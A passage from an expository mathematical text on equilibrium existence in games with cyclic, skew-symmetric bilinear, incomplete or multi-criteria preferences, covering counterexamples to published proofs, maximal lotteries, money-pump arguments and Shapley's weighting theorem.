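(1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1/2, 0, …), (0, 0, 1/3, …), …

S is compact. Every point of its convex hull is an average of finitely many of these sequences, so it has only finitely many non-zero terms. The sequence z = (1/2, 1/8, 1/24, …), whose kth term is 1/(k2^k), is therefore not in the hull. Let z_n be z with every term after the nth replaced by zero. Each z_n is in the hull, with weights 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^n on the first n non-zero sequences and the remaining weight on the zero sequence.

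Let F(0) = S, and let F(1/n) be S shifted by z − z_n. The shifts tend to zero, so F is upper semicontinuous. But co F(1/n) contains z_n + (z − z_n) = z for every n, while co F(0) does not contain z. The set of all sequences other than z is open and contains co F(0) but not co F(1/n) for any n, so co F is not upper semicontinuous.

Rim and Kim repair the step by taking the closure of the hull, which preserves upper semicontinuity in their setting. The final contradiction then requires the stronger assumption that x_i is not in the closure of the convex hull of the better replies. This assumption fails whenever an expected-utility player has a better reply, because a player who prefers y_i to x_i also prefers every mixture of the two that gives y_i positive weight, and these mixtures come arbitrarily close to x_i. In finite dimensions Rim and Kim need only the usual assumption, and they allow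 countably many players.

The objection to Borglin and Keiding's proof concerns the number of players. An intersection of finitely many open sets is open, but an infinite intersection need not be. In an abstract economy, a profile y satisfies all the constraints at x when y_i is in A_i(x) for every i. The lower section of y, which is the set of all such x, is therefore an intersection of one open set per player. Suppose player i may always choose any number in [0, 1) but may choose 1 only if player 1's current strategy is below 1/i. With infinitely many players, everyone can choose 1 only when player 1's current strategy is 0, and the profiles with this property do not form an open set.

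The problem does not arise in a game without such limits. If the game had no equilibrium, the sets U_i would cover the compact set X, so finitely many of them would be enough to cover it. We could then build Q from those players alone. With open lower sections, the one-player theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, so the argument works for any number of players.

Tan and Yuan (1994), in *Maximal Elements and Equilibria for W-Majorised Preferences*, also prove a theorem for games with any number of players, even uncountably many, by considering a single player who wants to change strategy. Their majorants are upper semicontinuous, with closed convex values that never contain the current strategy, so the theorem excludes expected-utility players with better replies for the same reason that Rim and Kim's repair does.

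Yannelis and Prabhakar's selection proof avoids both difficulties. It takes the convex hull of P_i before making a selection, which preserves open lower sections in any dimension, and it keeps each player's limits separate. It requires each strategy set to be metrisable, meaning that its topology comes from a distance function. A product of countably many metrisable sets is metrisable, but an uncountable product may not be, so their proof covers only countably many agents. Bhowmik and Yannelis have since used selections to prove that an equilibrium exists in abstract economies with a measure space of agents, which can include a continuum.

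### Comparing the three proofs

All three proofs assume compact convex strategy sets and some form of the condition that x_i is not in co P_i(x). The table lists the other assumptions each proof needs for a game.

| | Selection proof | Shafer and Sonnenschein | Borglin and Keiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity of P_i | Lower semicontinuous | Open graph | Open lower sections |
| Main tools | Michael's theorem, then Kakutani's or Brouwer's | Distance function, then Kakutani's theorem | Majorants, then the KKM lemma |
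| Infinite-dimensional strategy sets | Yes, with open lower sections and metrisable sets | Only with a stronger convexity assumption | Yes |
| Infinitely many players | Countably many, with open lower sections | Countably many, if each strategy set is finite-dimensional | Any number, but limits on strategies cause difficulties |

Neither of Yannelis and Prabhakar's objections affects a finite game, which has finitely many players whose mixed strategies lie in Euclidean space. If the players' preferences over lotteries have open graphs, all three proofs apply. Shafer and Sonnenschein's then needs the fewest tools, little more than the theorem Nash used in 1950. The selection proof's weaker assumption is harder to use in such a game, because one has to check it for P_i itself and not just for preferences over lotteries.

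## Cyclic preferences over lotteries

A player whose preferences among sure outcomes form a cycle can still have convex and continuous preferences over lotteries. The best-known such preferences are skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB). They are close enough to expected utility that Nash's 1951 proof works for them with one substitution.

### Skew-symmetric bilinear preferences

An SSB preference compares two lotteries p and q using a function φ of both. (In this section φ is a number-valued function, not a correspondence.) The person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) > 0. The function has two properties:

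- *Skew-symmetry.* φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so φ(p, p) = 0.
- *Bilinearity.* φ is linear in each lottery when the other is fixed.

By bilinearity, the values of φ for pairs of sure outcomes determine all the rest:

φ(p, q) = the sum, over all outcomes a and b, of p(a)q(b)φ(a, b).

This is the average of φ(a, b) when a comes from p and b comes independently from q.

Expected utility is the case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p. With three outcomes, φ has this form exactly when φ(a, b) + φ(b, c) + φ(c, a) = 0.

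SSB preferences satisfy the conditions of the earlier existence theorems. Their graph is open because φ is continuous. The lotteries preferred to p form a convex set because φ(q, p) is linear in q, and p is not among them because φ(p, p) = 0.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that a preference has an SSB representation exactly when it is continuous, convex in a somewhat stronger sense, and symmetric. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle, and the lotteries indifferent to a given one lie on a straight line. Symmetry means that these lines are either all parallel or all meet at a single point. They are parallel for expected utility. If they meet outside the triangle, the preference is still transitive, and the person ranks lotteries by expected utility divided by an expected weight. If they meet inside the triangle, the preference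 is cyclic.

### Where such preferences come from

Regret is one possible source of cyclic preferences. In Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory, a person who receives a after giving up b also cares about how b would have turned out. We can read φ(a, b) as the net advantage of having a and missing b. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory coincides with SSB theory when the lotteries are independent.

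Cycles can also arise when a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. Under this rule, φ(a, b) is 1 if a is better than b, −1 if it is worse, and 0 if they tie. Preferences over lotteries can then be cyclic even when the person ranks the prizes themselves in the ordinary way, with larger prizes being better.

| Lottery | Prizes |
| --- | --- |
| X | 3 for certain |
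| Y | 5 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.6 |
| Z | 4 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4 |

X gives a larger prize than Y with probability 0.6. Y gives a larger prize than Z with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and Z gives a larger prize than X with probability 0.6. The person therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

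Preferences over sure outcomes can also be cyclic when the options have several attributes, as with Ben's flats. Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* describes a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen preferred whichever partner was better on two of the three attributes, which gave a cycle, and the other 45 had transitive preferences.

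A player can also be a group that decides by majority vote. The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is transitive. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018), in *Nash and Bayes–Nash equilibria in strategic-form games with intransitivities*, give this as a natural way for intransitive preferences to enter games.

### A cycle of three options

Suppose a person compares a, b and c with

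φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 2, φ(c, a) = 3.

They prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so none of the three is maximal. But consider the lottery m that gives a probability 1/3, b probability 1/2 and c probability 1/6:

- φ(m, a) = (1/2)(−1) + (1/6)(3) = 0.
- φ(m, b) = (1/3)(1) + (1/6)(−2) = 0.
- φ(m, c) = (1/3)(−3) + (1/2)(2) = 0.

By linearity, φ(m, q) = 0 for every lottery q, so the person prefers nothing to m.

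There is no other maximal lottery. If a lottery with probabilities α, β and γ is maximal, the player cannot prefer a, b or c to it, which requires 3γ ≥ β, α ≥ 2γ and 2β ≥ 3α. Together these give β ≥ 1.5α ≥ 3γ ≥ β, so all the inequalities are equalities. The probability of each option is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. For example, b has the highest probability because the preference for c over a is the strongest.

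Whether an equal mixture of the three options is maximal depends on these strengths. In our example it is not, because the person prefers both b and c to it. It would be maximal if all three values of φ were 1. Ben's values would all be 1 if he preferred whichever lottery was more likely to give him the better flat.

Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. Majorities prefer A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The same rule gives weights of 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C. The fourth proposal, D, loses to this mixture and gets no weight. Since budgets are divisible, the delegates can adopt the mixture as a compromise budget instead of drawing lots.

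### Why a maximal lottery exists

The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that every SSB preference over finitely many outcomes has a maximal lottery. If one player chooses a lottery p, another chooses a lottery q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q), then by the theorem there is a number v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v and the second can avoid paying more than v.

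By skew-symmetry, the two players are in the same position, so each can guarantee a gain of at least v. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, v cannot be positive. The second player can limit their loss to v, so the first can too, and v cannot be negative either. Hence v = 0, and some lottery p satisfies φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q.

Researchers in several fields use this solution. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies it to a population's pairwise preferences and gives two of its names, maximal lottery and von Neumann winner.

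But a maximal lottery may be no better than any other lottery. In the three-option cycle, m ties with every other lottery, even though none of the others is maximal. With expected utility, any lottery that ties with a maximal one is also maximal.

This difference matters when several people share a set of objects by lottery. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) gives an example with three people and three objects. The first two people prefer a to b and b to c. The third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c, and so is also indifferent between an equal chance of b or c and any other lottery. Suppose the third person has this equal chance of b or c, and each of the others has a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/4 chance each of b and c. Giving the third person c for certain, and each of the others an equal chance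 of a or b, benefits the first two and leaves the third indifferent. But the third person now prefers the others' lotteries to c.

Becker and colleagues prove that in this example every assignment either leaves room for such an improvement or makes someone envious. They also prove that, whenever preferences are continuous and convex, there is an envy-free assignment that no other assignment improves on for everyone at once. In their proof, people spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting the objects, and Kakutani's theorem is used to show that market-clearing prices exist.

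### Nash's proof with φ in place of payoffs

*Every finite game in which the players have SSB preferences over lotteries has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.*

Germain Kreweras proved this in 1961. Peter Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal proved it again in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986). Their argument closely follows Nash's and, as Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean point out, uses only Brouwer's theorem.

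For profiles x and y, let φ_i(y, x) be player i's comparison of the lotteries they produce. For each pure strategy s of player i, let

g_s(x) = φ_i((s, x_{−i}), x) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

This replaces the payoff gain from switching to s in Nash's function, and the rest of the function stays the same. If G is the total of player i's gains, the new probability of s is

(x_i(s) + g_s(x)) / (1 + G).

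Doing this for every player gives a continuous function on the set of profiles, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x.

We need to show that all the gains are zero at x. The lottery that x produces is the average of the lotteries from player i's pure strategies, with weights x_i(s). Bilinearity and skew-symmetry therefore give

the sum over s of x_i(s)φ_i((s, x_{−i}), x) = φ_i(x, x) = 0.

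The terms with x_i(s) > 0 can't all be positive, so at least one pure strategy s with x_i(s) > 0 has no gain. Its new probability is x_i(s)/(1 + G). At a fixed point this equals x_i(s), which is positive, so G = 0. Then no pure strategy is preferred to x_i. By linearity, no mixed strategy is either, so x is an equilibrium.

With expected utility, some pure strategy in use offers no gain because the pure strategies in use cannot all have expected payoffs above the average. With SSB preferences, the existence of such a strategy follows from φ_i(x, x) = 0, and the proof does not require ranking the alternatives to x_i against each other.

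Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean also describe a way to treat the players as one decision-maker. Add up their comparisons to get

F(y, x) = the sum over i of φ_i((y_i, x_{−i}), x).

A profile x is an equilibrium exactly when F(y, x) ≤ 0 for every profile y. If no player has a better reply, every term of F(y, x) is at most zero. Conversely, if F(y, x) is never positive, then player i has no better reply, because all the other terms are zero when y differs from x only in player i's strategy. Since F is linear in y and F(x, x) = 0, the one-player theorem gives an x for which F(y, x) is never positive. This is simpler than Borglin and Keiding's method because we can add the values of φ_i, and a general preference relation has no such values.

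### Two reasons to mix

Fishburn and Rosenthal used an example to show that SSB players have two reasons to mix strategies. Mixing hides a player's choice from an opponent, as in matching pennies, and it resolves the dilemma created by a player's own cyclic preferences. The second reason applies even without an opponent, since a single player facing the three-option cycle has an equilibrium only by mixing.

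In equilibrium, an expected-utility player is indifferent among the pure strategies she mixes. A player with the three-option cycle is indifferent between m and each option, but not among the options themselves. If she draws a from the lottery, she would rather have c. The mixture therefore settles her choice only if she must accept the result of the draw or if, as with the budgets, she can have the mixture itself.

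### An equilibrium with an irrational probability

Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 2 maximises expected payoff and receives 1 at TR and BL and 0 otherwise. Player 1 has SSB preferences with

φ(TL, BL) = 1, φ(TR, BR) = −2, φ(TL, BR) = φ(TR, BL) = 0.

Let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. To compare T with B, player 1 takes one outcome from each of two independent lotteries, and both lotteries depend on q:

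φ(T, B) = q²(1) + 2q(1 − q)(0) + (1 − q)²(−2) = q² − 2(1 − q)².

By bilinearity, changing p to p′ gives φ = (p′ − p)(q² − 2(1 − q)²). Player 1 therefore wants a higher p when q² is greater than 2(1 − q)², and a lower p when it is less. The two are equal when q = √2(1 − q), or

q = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

If q were above 2 − √2, player 1 would play T, and player 2 would then want q = 0. If q were below 2 − √2, player 1 would play B, and player 2 would then want q = 1. The only equilibrium therefore has q = 2 − √2 and p = 1/2, since player 2 mixes only when p = 1/2.

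Suppose an expected-utility player gains 1 by playing T instead of B against L, and loses 2 by doing so against R. If the opponent plays L with probability q, the expected gain from T over B is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, so the player is indifferent at q = 2/3. More generally, every two-player game with rational expected-utility payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities (Orzech and Rinard, 2025, *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*). This is because the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know which pure strategies the players use.

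With three players this is no longer true, because a player's gain can involve the product of the other two players' probabilities. Orzech and Rinard construct a three-player game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. For every number of players above three, they construct a game whose equilibrium probabilities cannot be written using roots. In our two-player game, a quadratic equation arises because player 2's probability appears in both of the lotteries that player 1 compares.

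The irrational probability does not depend on a cycle. We left player 1's comparisons of TL with TR and of BL with BR unspecified because they cancel out in φ(T, B).

- If she prefers TR to TL and BL to BR, she has a cycle, in which TL beats BL, BL beats BR, BR beats TR, and TR beats TL.
- If φ(TL, TR) = 2 and φ(BR, BL) = 1, her preferences are transitive. She ranks lotteries by the probability of TL or BR, divided by one plus the probability of TR.

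The equilibrium is the same in both cases. What produces the square root is the departure from expected utility.

### Cycles and the independence axiom

SSB preferences can violate the independence axiom of expected utility as well as transitivity. Under independence, a person prefers p to q exactly when they prefer a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r, and the same holds if the coin is biased. If preferences satisfy this axiom but contain cycles, a maximal lottery may not exist.

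Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and satisfies independence. Then moving a little probability from b to a, from c to b or from a to c improves a lottery whenever the lottery gives positive probability to the option that loses it. Every lottery gives some option positive probability, so every lottery can be improved. Convexity fails because making all three moves in equal amounts leaves the lottery unchanged. With an SSB preference, by contrast, whether moving probability from b to a is an improvement depends on the current lottery.

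This problem can't arise from one player's choices alone if she has only two pure strategies, because she can only shift probability from one to the other or back. *Coalitional strategic games* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists if every player has two pure strategies, even when preferences are cyclic. It represents these preferences with a form of expected utility for coalitions that Hara and colleagues developed from the independence axiom in 2019.

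### Choice rules

The choice rules that Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer study need not come from any preference, but they include those derived from SSB preferences. To apply Kakutani's theorem, they must show that each player always has an acceptable strategy, and they derive this from conditions on simpler choices. One condition is that if z is a mixture of several strategies, then for at least one of them, z is acceptable when the choice is limited to z, that strategy and mixtures of the two.

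SSB preferences satisfy this condition for the same reason that Nash's argument works. If z is a weighted average of x_1, …, x_k, then the average of φ(z, x_1), …, φ(z, x_k) with the same weights is φ(z, z) = 0, so at least one φ(z, x_i) is nonnegative.

Some rules have equilibria without satisfying the condition. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed a model in which players try each pure strategy once, each time against a new draw of the others' strategies, then choose the one that gave the highest payoff. Suppose one strategy always yields 1, and another yields 3 against L and 0 against R. If the opponent plays L with probability 0.6, an expected-utility player always chooses the risky strategy, which yields 1.8 on average. A player who follows the trial procedure chooses it only if they tried it against L, which happens with probability 0.6.

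In equilibrium, each player uses each strategy with the probability that it comes out best in the trials. Osborne and Rubinstein proved existence for symmetric two-player games in which players break ties with equal probabilities. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer allow any way of breaking ties, which makes the set of possible choices convex, and use Kakutani's theorem to extend the result to all finite games.

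Rock–paper–scissors shows why the condition on mixtures fails for these players. Suppose a win pays 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, and the opponent plays each move with probability 1/3. The equal mixture has an expected payoff of 1 in every trial, but any single move pays 2 a third of the time. A player who compares the mixture with any single move will therefore sometimes choose the move. The equal mixture is still an equilibrium, both in Nash's sense and under the trial procedure.

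### Quasi-transitive preferences

A preference is quasi-transitive if strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. For example, someone who likes sweet coffee may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, but prefer three lumps to one because they can taste that three is sweeter.

In *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive*, Kaushik Basu and Prasanta Pattanaik give axioms under which games whose players have quasi-transitive preferences have Nash equilibria. They use partial representations. A function u partially represents a person's preference if u(p) > u(q) whenever the person prefers p to q, though u(p) may also exceed u(q) when the person is indifferent between them. Any lottery that maximises u is then maximal for the preference, since any lottery preferred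 to it would have a higher value of u.

If each player's preference over lotteries has a partial representation by expected utility, we can apply Nash's theorem to those utilities, and every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium for the original preferences. For example, a player who ignores differences in expected utility smaller than some threshold has such a representation. The original game may have further equilibria, because this player will also stay with a strategy whose expected utility is less than the threshold below the best.

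### The case against cyclic preferences

The coffee drinker's preferences become cyclic if they prefer less sugar whenever they cannot taste a difference. They then prefer one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses this example to argue that such preferences are irrational. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to a paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

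In the standard version, the drinker starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. They then pay a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves them with A again but less money.

A drinker who knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the loss. They foresee that if they reach B, they will pay to get A back, so the second trade leads to A minus the payment. Because they prefer C to that, they make the first trade, refuse the second, and keep C without paying anything.

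Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" defeats this reply by changing the order of the offers. The drinker again starts with A:

1. They can pay a small sum now and keep A for good. Otherwise they go to step 2.
2. They can trade A for B and stop. Otherwise they go to step 3.
3. They can trade A for C or keep A without paying.

At step 3 they would choose C, so the choice at step 2 is between B and C, and they would choose B. The choice at step 1 is therefore between B and A minus a small sum. If the sum is small enough, their foresight leads them to pay it, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

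Peter Fishburn defended cyclic preferences for many years. According to Brandl and Brandt, Fishburn (1991) replied in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* that the money-pump argument uses money, which people rank transitively, to judge someone whose preferences are not transitive. This is a fair objection to judging a series of trades only by its first and last positions. It has less force against Gustafsson's version, because the drinker also prefers A to A with less money, and could have had A.

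Brandl and Brandt add that money pumps depend on offering the options separately. Someone who could choose any lottery over A, B and C would choose the maximal one and would not want to exchange it for any other lottery. But this protects the drinker only until the draw, because if the lottery selects A, they would pay to exchange it for C. Tossing a coin at each step of the Upfront Money Pump does not help either, because each choice is between two options and the drinker strictly prefers one of them. They would have to choose a lottery at the start and keep to its result, and Gustafsson argues that relying on such resolve also has problems.

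Fishburn's work with Irving LaValle supports part of this criticism. In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, LaValle and Fishburn (1988) argue that intelligent people and groups often have good reasons for cyclic preferences. They compare three ways of handling a decision that can be made in stages. One treats it as a single choice, while in the other two the decision maker first chooses a subset of the options and then chooses from it. All three lead to the same result if preferences are transitive, even without expected utility, but the results can differ radically if preferences are intransitive. LaValle and Fishburn accept this as an argument for transitivity.

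Money pumps do not affect the existence theorem for SSB games, because each player chooses a mixed strategy only once. They matter when we apply the theorem to a game with several moves. We can turn such a game into one with a single choice by treating each complete plan as a pure strategy, and the theorem then gives an equilibrium in plans. But a player with cyclic preferences may want to abandon her plan partway through, even if everyone else follows theirs.

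## Incomplete preferences and games with several criteria

Incomplete preferences without cycles are usually easier to handle than cyclic ones. If some expected-utility function agrees with all of a player's strict preferences, we can apply Nash's theorem to that function, as with quasi-transitive preferences. For a player who judges outcomes by several criteria, a weighted sum of the criteria is such a function.

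### Two preferences from the same criteria

Suppose a player has k criteria, c_1, …, c_k. Each criterion gives every outcome a number, and the player values a lottery on that criterion by its expected value. The k numbers together form a vector payoff. We can derive a strict preference from them in two ways:

- *All criteria rise.* The player prefers y to x if c_j(y) > c_j(x) for every j.
- *None falls and one rises.* The player prefers y to x if c_j(y) ≥ c_j(x) for every j, with a strict inequality for at least one j.

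Someone who has (2, 2) prefers (3, 3) under both definitions, but prefers (3, 2) only under "none falls and one rises". They cannot compare (3, 1) with (2, 2) under either definition.

Both preferences are transitive and convex. The "all rise" preference also has an open graph, but the "none falls and one rises" preference may not, because a tiny change can turn a tie on one criterion into a loss.

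Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, proves that a strict preference over lotteries has the "all rise" form if it is transitive, satisfies the independence axiom, has open upper and lower sections and never ranks a lottery above itself. The form may need infinitely many criteria.

### Shapley, Aumann and Bade

An early theorem on games with vector payoffs came out of a military problem. Fred Rigby's operations research group was studying combat in which one side tried to move its forces and the other tried to stop it. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and losses for the moving side. To combine these into a single payoff, the group needed to know how many losses an hour's delay was worth, but its attempts to estimate this failed completely. It instead solved the game for several arbitrary exchange rates, and the problem later reached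 Lloyd Shapley. Rigby tells this story in a note to *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959).

Shapley (1956) had already solved the problem in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He considers two players, one of whom wants to increase every component of a vector while the other wants to decrease them. A profile is a weak equilibrium if neither player can improve all components, and a strong equilibrium if neither can improve one without worsening another, so every strong equilibrium is also weak.

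Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) starts from preferences over lotteries instead of criteria, and develops a counterpart to expected-utility theory for people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries. The aim is to find a single utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected value and indifferent lotteries the same value. As Evren explains, any lottery that maximises such a function is maximal, but the function does not show which lotteries the person cannot compare. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the original theorems, which was false as stated but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference.

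In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade (2005) extended the results on finite games to other strategy sets and applied them to competition between firms. A firm that cares about both profits and sales, for example, may be unable to compare a plan with higher profits to one with higher sales.

### Existence from weights

*Suppose that every player in a finite game judges mixed profiles by the expected values of finitely many criteria. Then the game has a Nash equilibrium, whether players require all criteria to rise or only that none falls and one rises.*

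For each player, choose positive weights w_1, …, w_k and let

U = w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k.

This is an expected-utility function, so Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium x of the game in which each player maximises their own U. If some player had a better reply at x under the original preference, that reply would raise at least one criterion and lower none. It would therefore also raise U, which is impossible. So x is an equilibrium of the original game.

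If a player prefers one outcome to another only when it scores higher on every criterion, the argument also works when some of that player's weights are zero, provided that at least one is positive.

### Every equilibrium comes from some weights

Shapley also proved the converse, that every equilibrium of a finite vector game is an equilibrium of some weighted game. Suppose x is an equilibrium when player i changes strategy only if every criterion rises. With the other players' strategies fixed, let F be the set of vectors that player i can reach, which is the convex hull of the vectors that i's pure strategies produce. Let v be player i's vector at x, and let G be the set of vectors that exceed v in every component.

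F and G are convex, and they have no point in common because i has no better reply. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are numbers a_1, …, a_k, not all zero, such that

a_1f_1 + … + a_kf_k ≤ a_1g_1 + … + a_kg_k

for every f in F and g in G. No a_j can be negative, because we could then make the right-hand side as low as we like by increasing g_j. Letting g approach v shows that no vector in F has a higher weighted sum than v. So x_i maximises the weighted sum with weights a_1, …, a_k. Doing this for each player gives a weighted game in which x is an equilibrium.

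The player whose undominated set was not convex has pure strategies A, B and C, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2). With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two criteria, A and C are both worth 2 and B only 1, so every strategy on the edge from A to C is a best reply. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the same is true of the edge from C to B. The best replies for any fixed weights form a convex set, but the undominated set is the union of the best replies for different weights, so it need not be convex.

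If players require only that none falls and one rises, we need positive weights. With a weight of zero, a player could maximise the weighted sum while passing up a free improvement on the criterion that the weights ignore. Shapley shows that positive weights exist because F is a polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points:

1. Let E be the set of vectors that are no higher in any component than some vector in F. It is a polyhedron, and v lies on its boundary.
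2. Choose a hyperplane that touches E only in the smallest face containing v. As before, its weights are not negative.
3. Suppose the weight on criterion j were zero. Lowering component j of v would then leave the weighted sum unchanged, so the new vector would lie in the same face.
4. Because v is in the interior of that face, we could also move a little in the opposite direction, raising component j, and stay in E. But then some vector in F would be higher than v in component j and at least as high in every other, which contradicts the equilibrium.

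This can fail with infinitely many pure strategies. If F is a disc, the player cannot improve on its top point without losing on the vertical criterion. But the tangent there is horizontal, so the top point maximizes a weighted sum of the criteria only if the horizontal criterion has weight zero.

The players may need different weights, even if their interests are directly opposed. In Shapley's theorem, the weighted games therefore need not be zero-sum.

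### Bade's conditions

One of Bade's theorems does not require preferences to be defined by criteria. A completion of a preference is a complete and transitive preference that keeps all its strict preferences and indifferences. As Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025) restate the theorem in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, a strategy profile is an equilibrium of a game with transitive but incomplete preferences if and only if it is an equilibrium of at least one game formed by replacing each player's preference with a completion.

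Every equilibrium of a completed game is also an equilibrium of the original game, because a completion keeps all strict preferences. For the converse, suppose x is an equilibrium of the original game. We can declare that each player considers x at least as good as every profile they could reach from it by changing their own strategy. This does not contradict their strict preferences, since they prefer none of those profiles to x. A standard extension theorem, which Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 for partial orders, then lets us complete each player's preference. However, a completion need not be continuous or convex, so this theorem does not prove that an equilibrium exists.

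Bade assumes that the criteria are concave in the player's own strategy, so that weights can be used instead of arbitrary completions. This condition always holds for mixed strategies in a finite game, because expected values are linear. More generally, concavity makes the set E in Shapley's argument convex, so we can still separate it from the vectors that would be better than v. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues show that convexity of this set is enough even when the criteria are not concave.

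For "none falls and one rises", positive weights always lead to an equilibrium, but some equilibria may require a weight of zero, as with the disc. According to Evren, Bade removes this gap by assuming strict concavity. Every weighted sum then has a single maximiser, even if some weights are zero. No other strategy can raise one criterion without lowering another, because its weighted sum would be at least as high, making it a second maximiser.

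Without concavity, the game with weighted criteria may have no equilibrium for any positive weights. Suppose player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, both from [0, 1]. Player 2 wants b to be as close to a as possible, and player 1 has the criteria (1 − b)a² and b(1 − a)². No change in a raises both criteria, so under "all rise" every profile with a = b is an equilibrium. Now give the first criterion a weight w strictly between 0 and 1, and the second 1 − w. The weighted sum is strictly convex in a, so player 1 prefers an endpoint, with a = 1 if b is below w and a = 0 if b is above it. Player 2's best response is to choose the same endpoint, but player 1 then prefers the other one.

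Weighting the criteria can also miss equilibria when players cannot mix. In an example from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, a player has three pure strategies worth (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3). Neither of the other two beats (4, 4) on both criteria. But for any weights that sum to one, at least one of them has a weighted value of 4.5 or more, so (4, 4) is never the best. If the player can mix, an equal mixture of the other two is worth (4.5, 4.5), which dominates (4, 4). By contrast, when preferences over lotteries are complete and satisfy expected utility, a pure-strategy equilibrium remains an equilibrium if players can mix.

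### The two-criteria game again

In the two-by-two game used to illustrate the Gale and Mas-Colell theorem, player 1 plays T with probability p and receives p(3q − 1) on one criterion and p(3q − 2) on the other, where q is the probability that player 2 plays L. Give the first criterion weight w and the second 1 − w. The weighted payoff is

p(w(3q − 1) + (1 − w)(3q − 2)) = p(3q − 2 + w),

so player 1 is indifferent between T and B at

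q = 2/3 − w/3.

She plays T if q is higher and B if it is lower. Player 2 mixes only at p = 1/2, so for each w the weighted game has exactly one equilibrium.

| Weight on the first criterion | Equilibrium (p, q) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (1/2, 2/3) |
| 1/4 | (1/2, 7/12) |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 3/4 | (1/2, 5/12) |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/3) |

As w runs from 0 to 1, these equilibria cover the whole segment we found directly from the better replies. Requiring both weights to be positive removes the endpoints and leaves the equilibria under "none falls and one rises". Rigby expected strong and weak equilibria to differ mostly at such boundary points, but warned of exceptions.

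The weight affects player 2's strategy but not player 1's. Player 1 always plays T with probability 1/2 because that makes player 2 willing to mix, while player 2's probability has to make player 1 willing to mix.

### Equilibrium without lower semicontinuity

The weighting argument also covers some games in which the better-reply correspondence P_i is not lower semicontinuous. Suppose player 1 can take a shortcut that saves an hour but leads to a fine if player 2 inspects. She takes it with probability p, and player 2 inspects with probability t. Her criteria are p, the expected time saved, and −pt, the expected fine as a loss. She prefers a change if neither criterion falls and at least one rises.

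At t = 0 there is no risk of a fine, so she prefers every higher p. If t is positive, raising p increases the expected fine and lowering p gives up time, so she has no better reply. Thus P_1(p, 0) = (p, 1], while P_1(p, t) is empty for every positive t. The profiles at which she has a better reply do not form an open set, so P_1 is not lower semicontinuous and the general existence theorem does not apply.

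Suppose player 2 wants to inspect if p is above 1/2 and not to inspect if p is below 1/2. With equal weights, player 1's payoff is p(1 − t)/2, so she takes the shortcut for sure if t is below 1 and is indifferent if t = 1. The profiles with t = 1 and p at least 1/2 are therefore equilibria, and they remain equilibria under her original preference.

Other positive weights give equilibria with p = 1/2 and any t strictly between 0 and 1. As the weight on time goes to zero, so does t. But the limit, (1/2, 0), is not an equilibrium, because without inspections player 1 wants to take the shortcut for sure. The set of equilibria is therefore not closed, whereas it is always closed under the assumptions of the general theorem.

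Weights work here because they replace player 1's preference with a larger one that has an open graph. This is the idea behind majorants, except that a single weighted preference works at every profile.

The general theorem also covers games where the method of weights fails. A cyclic preference has no completion, so no weights can represent it. In the game with criteria (1 − b)a² and b(1 − a)², no positive weights give an equilibrium, but player 1's better-reply correspondence under "all rise" is always empty and therefore lower semicontinuous.

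### Too many equilibria

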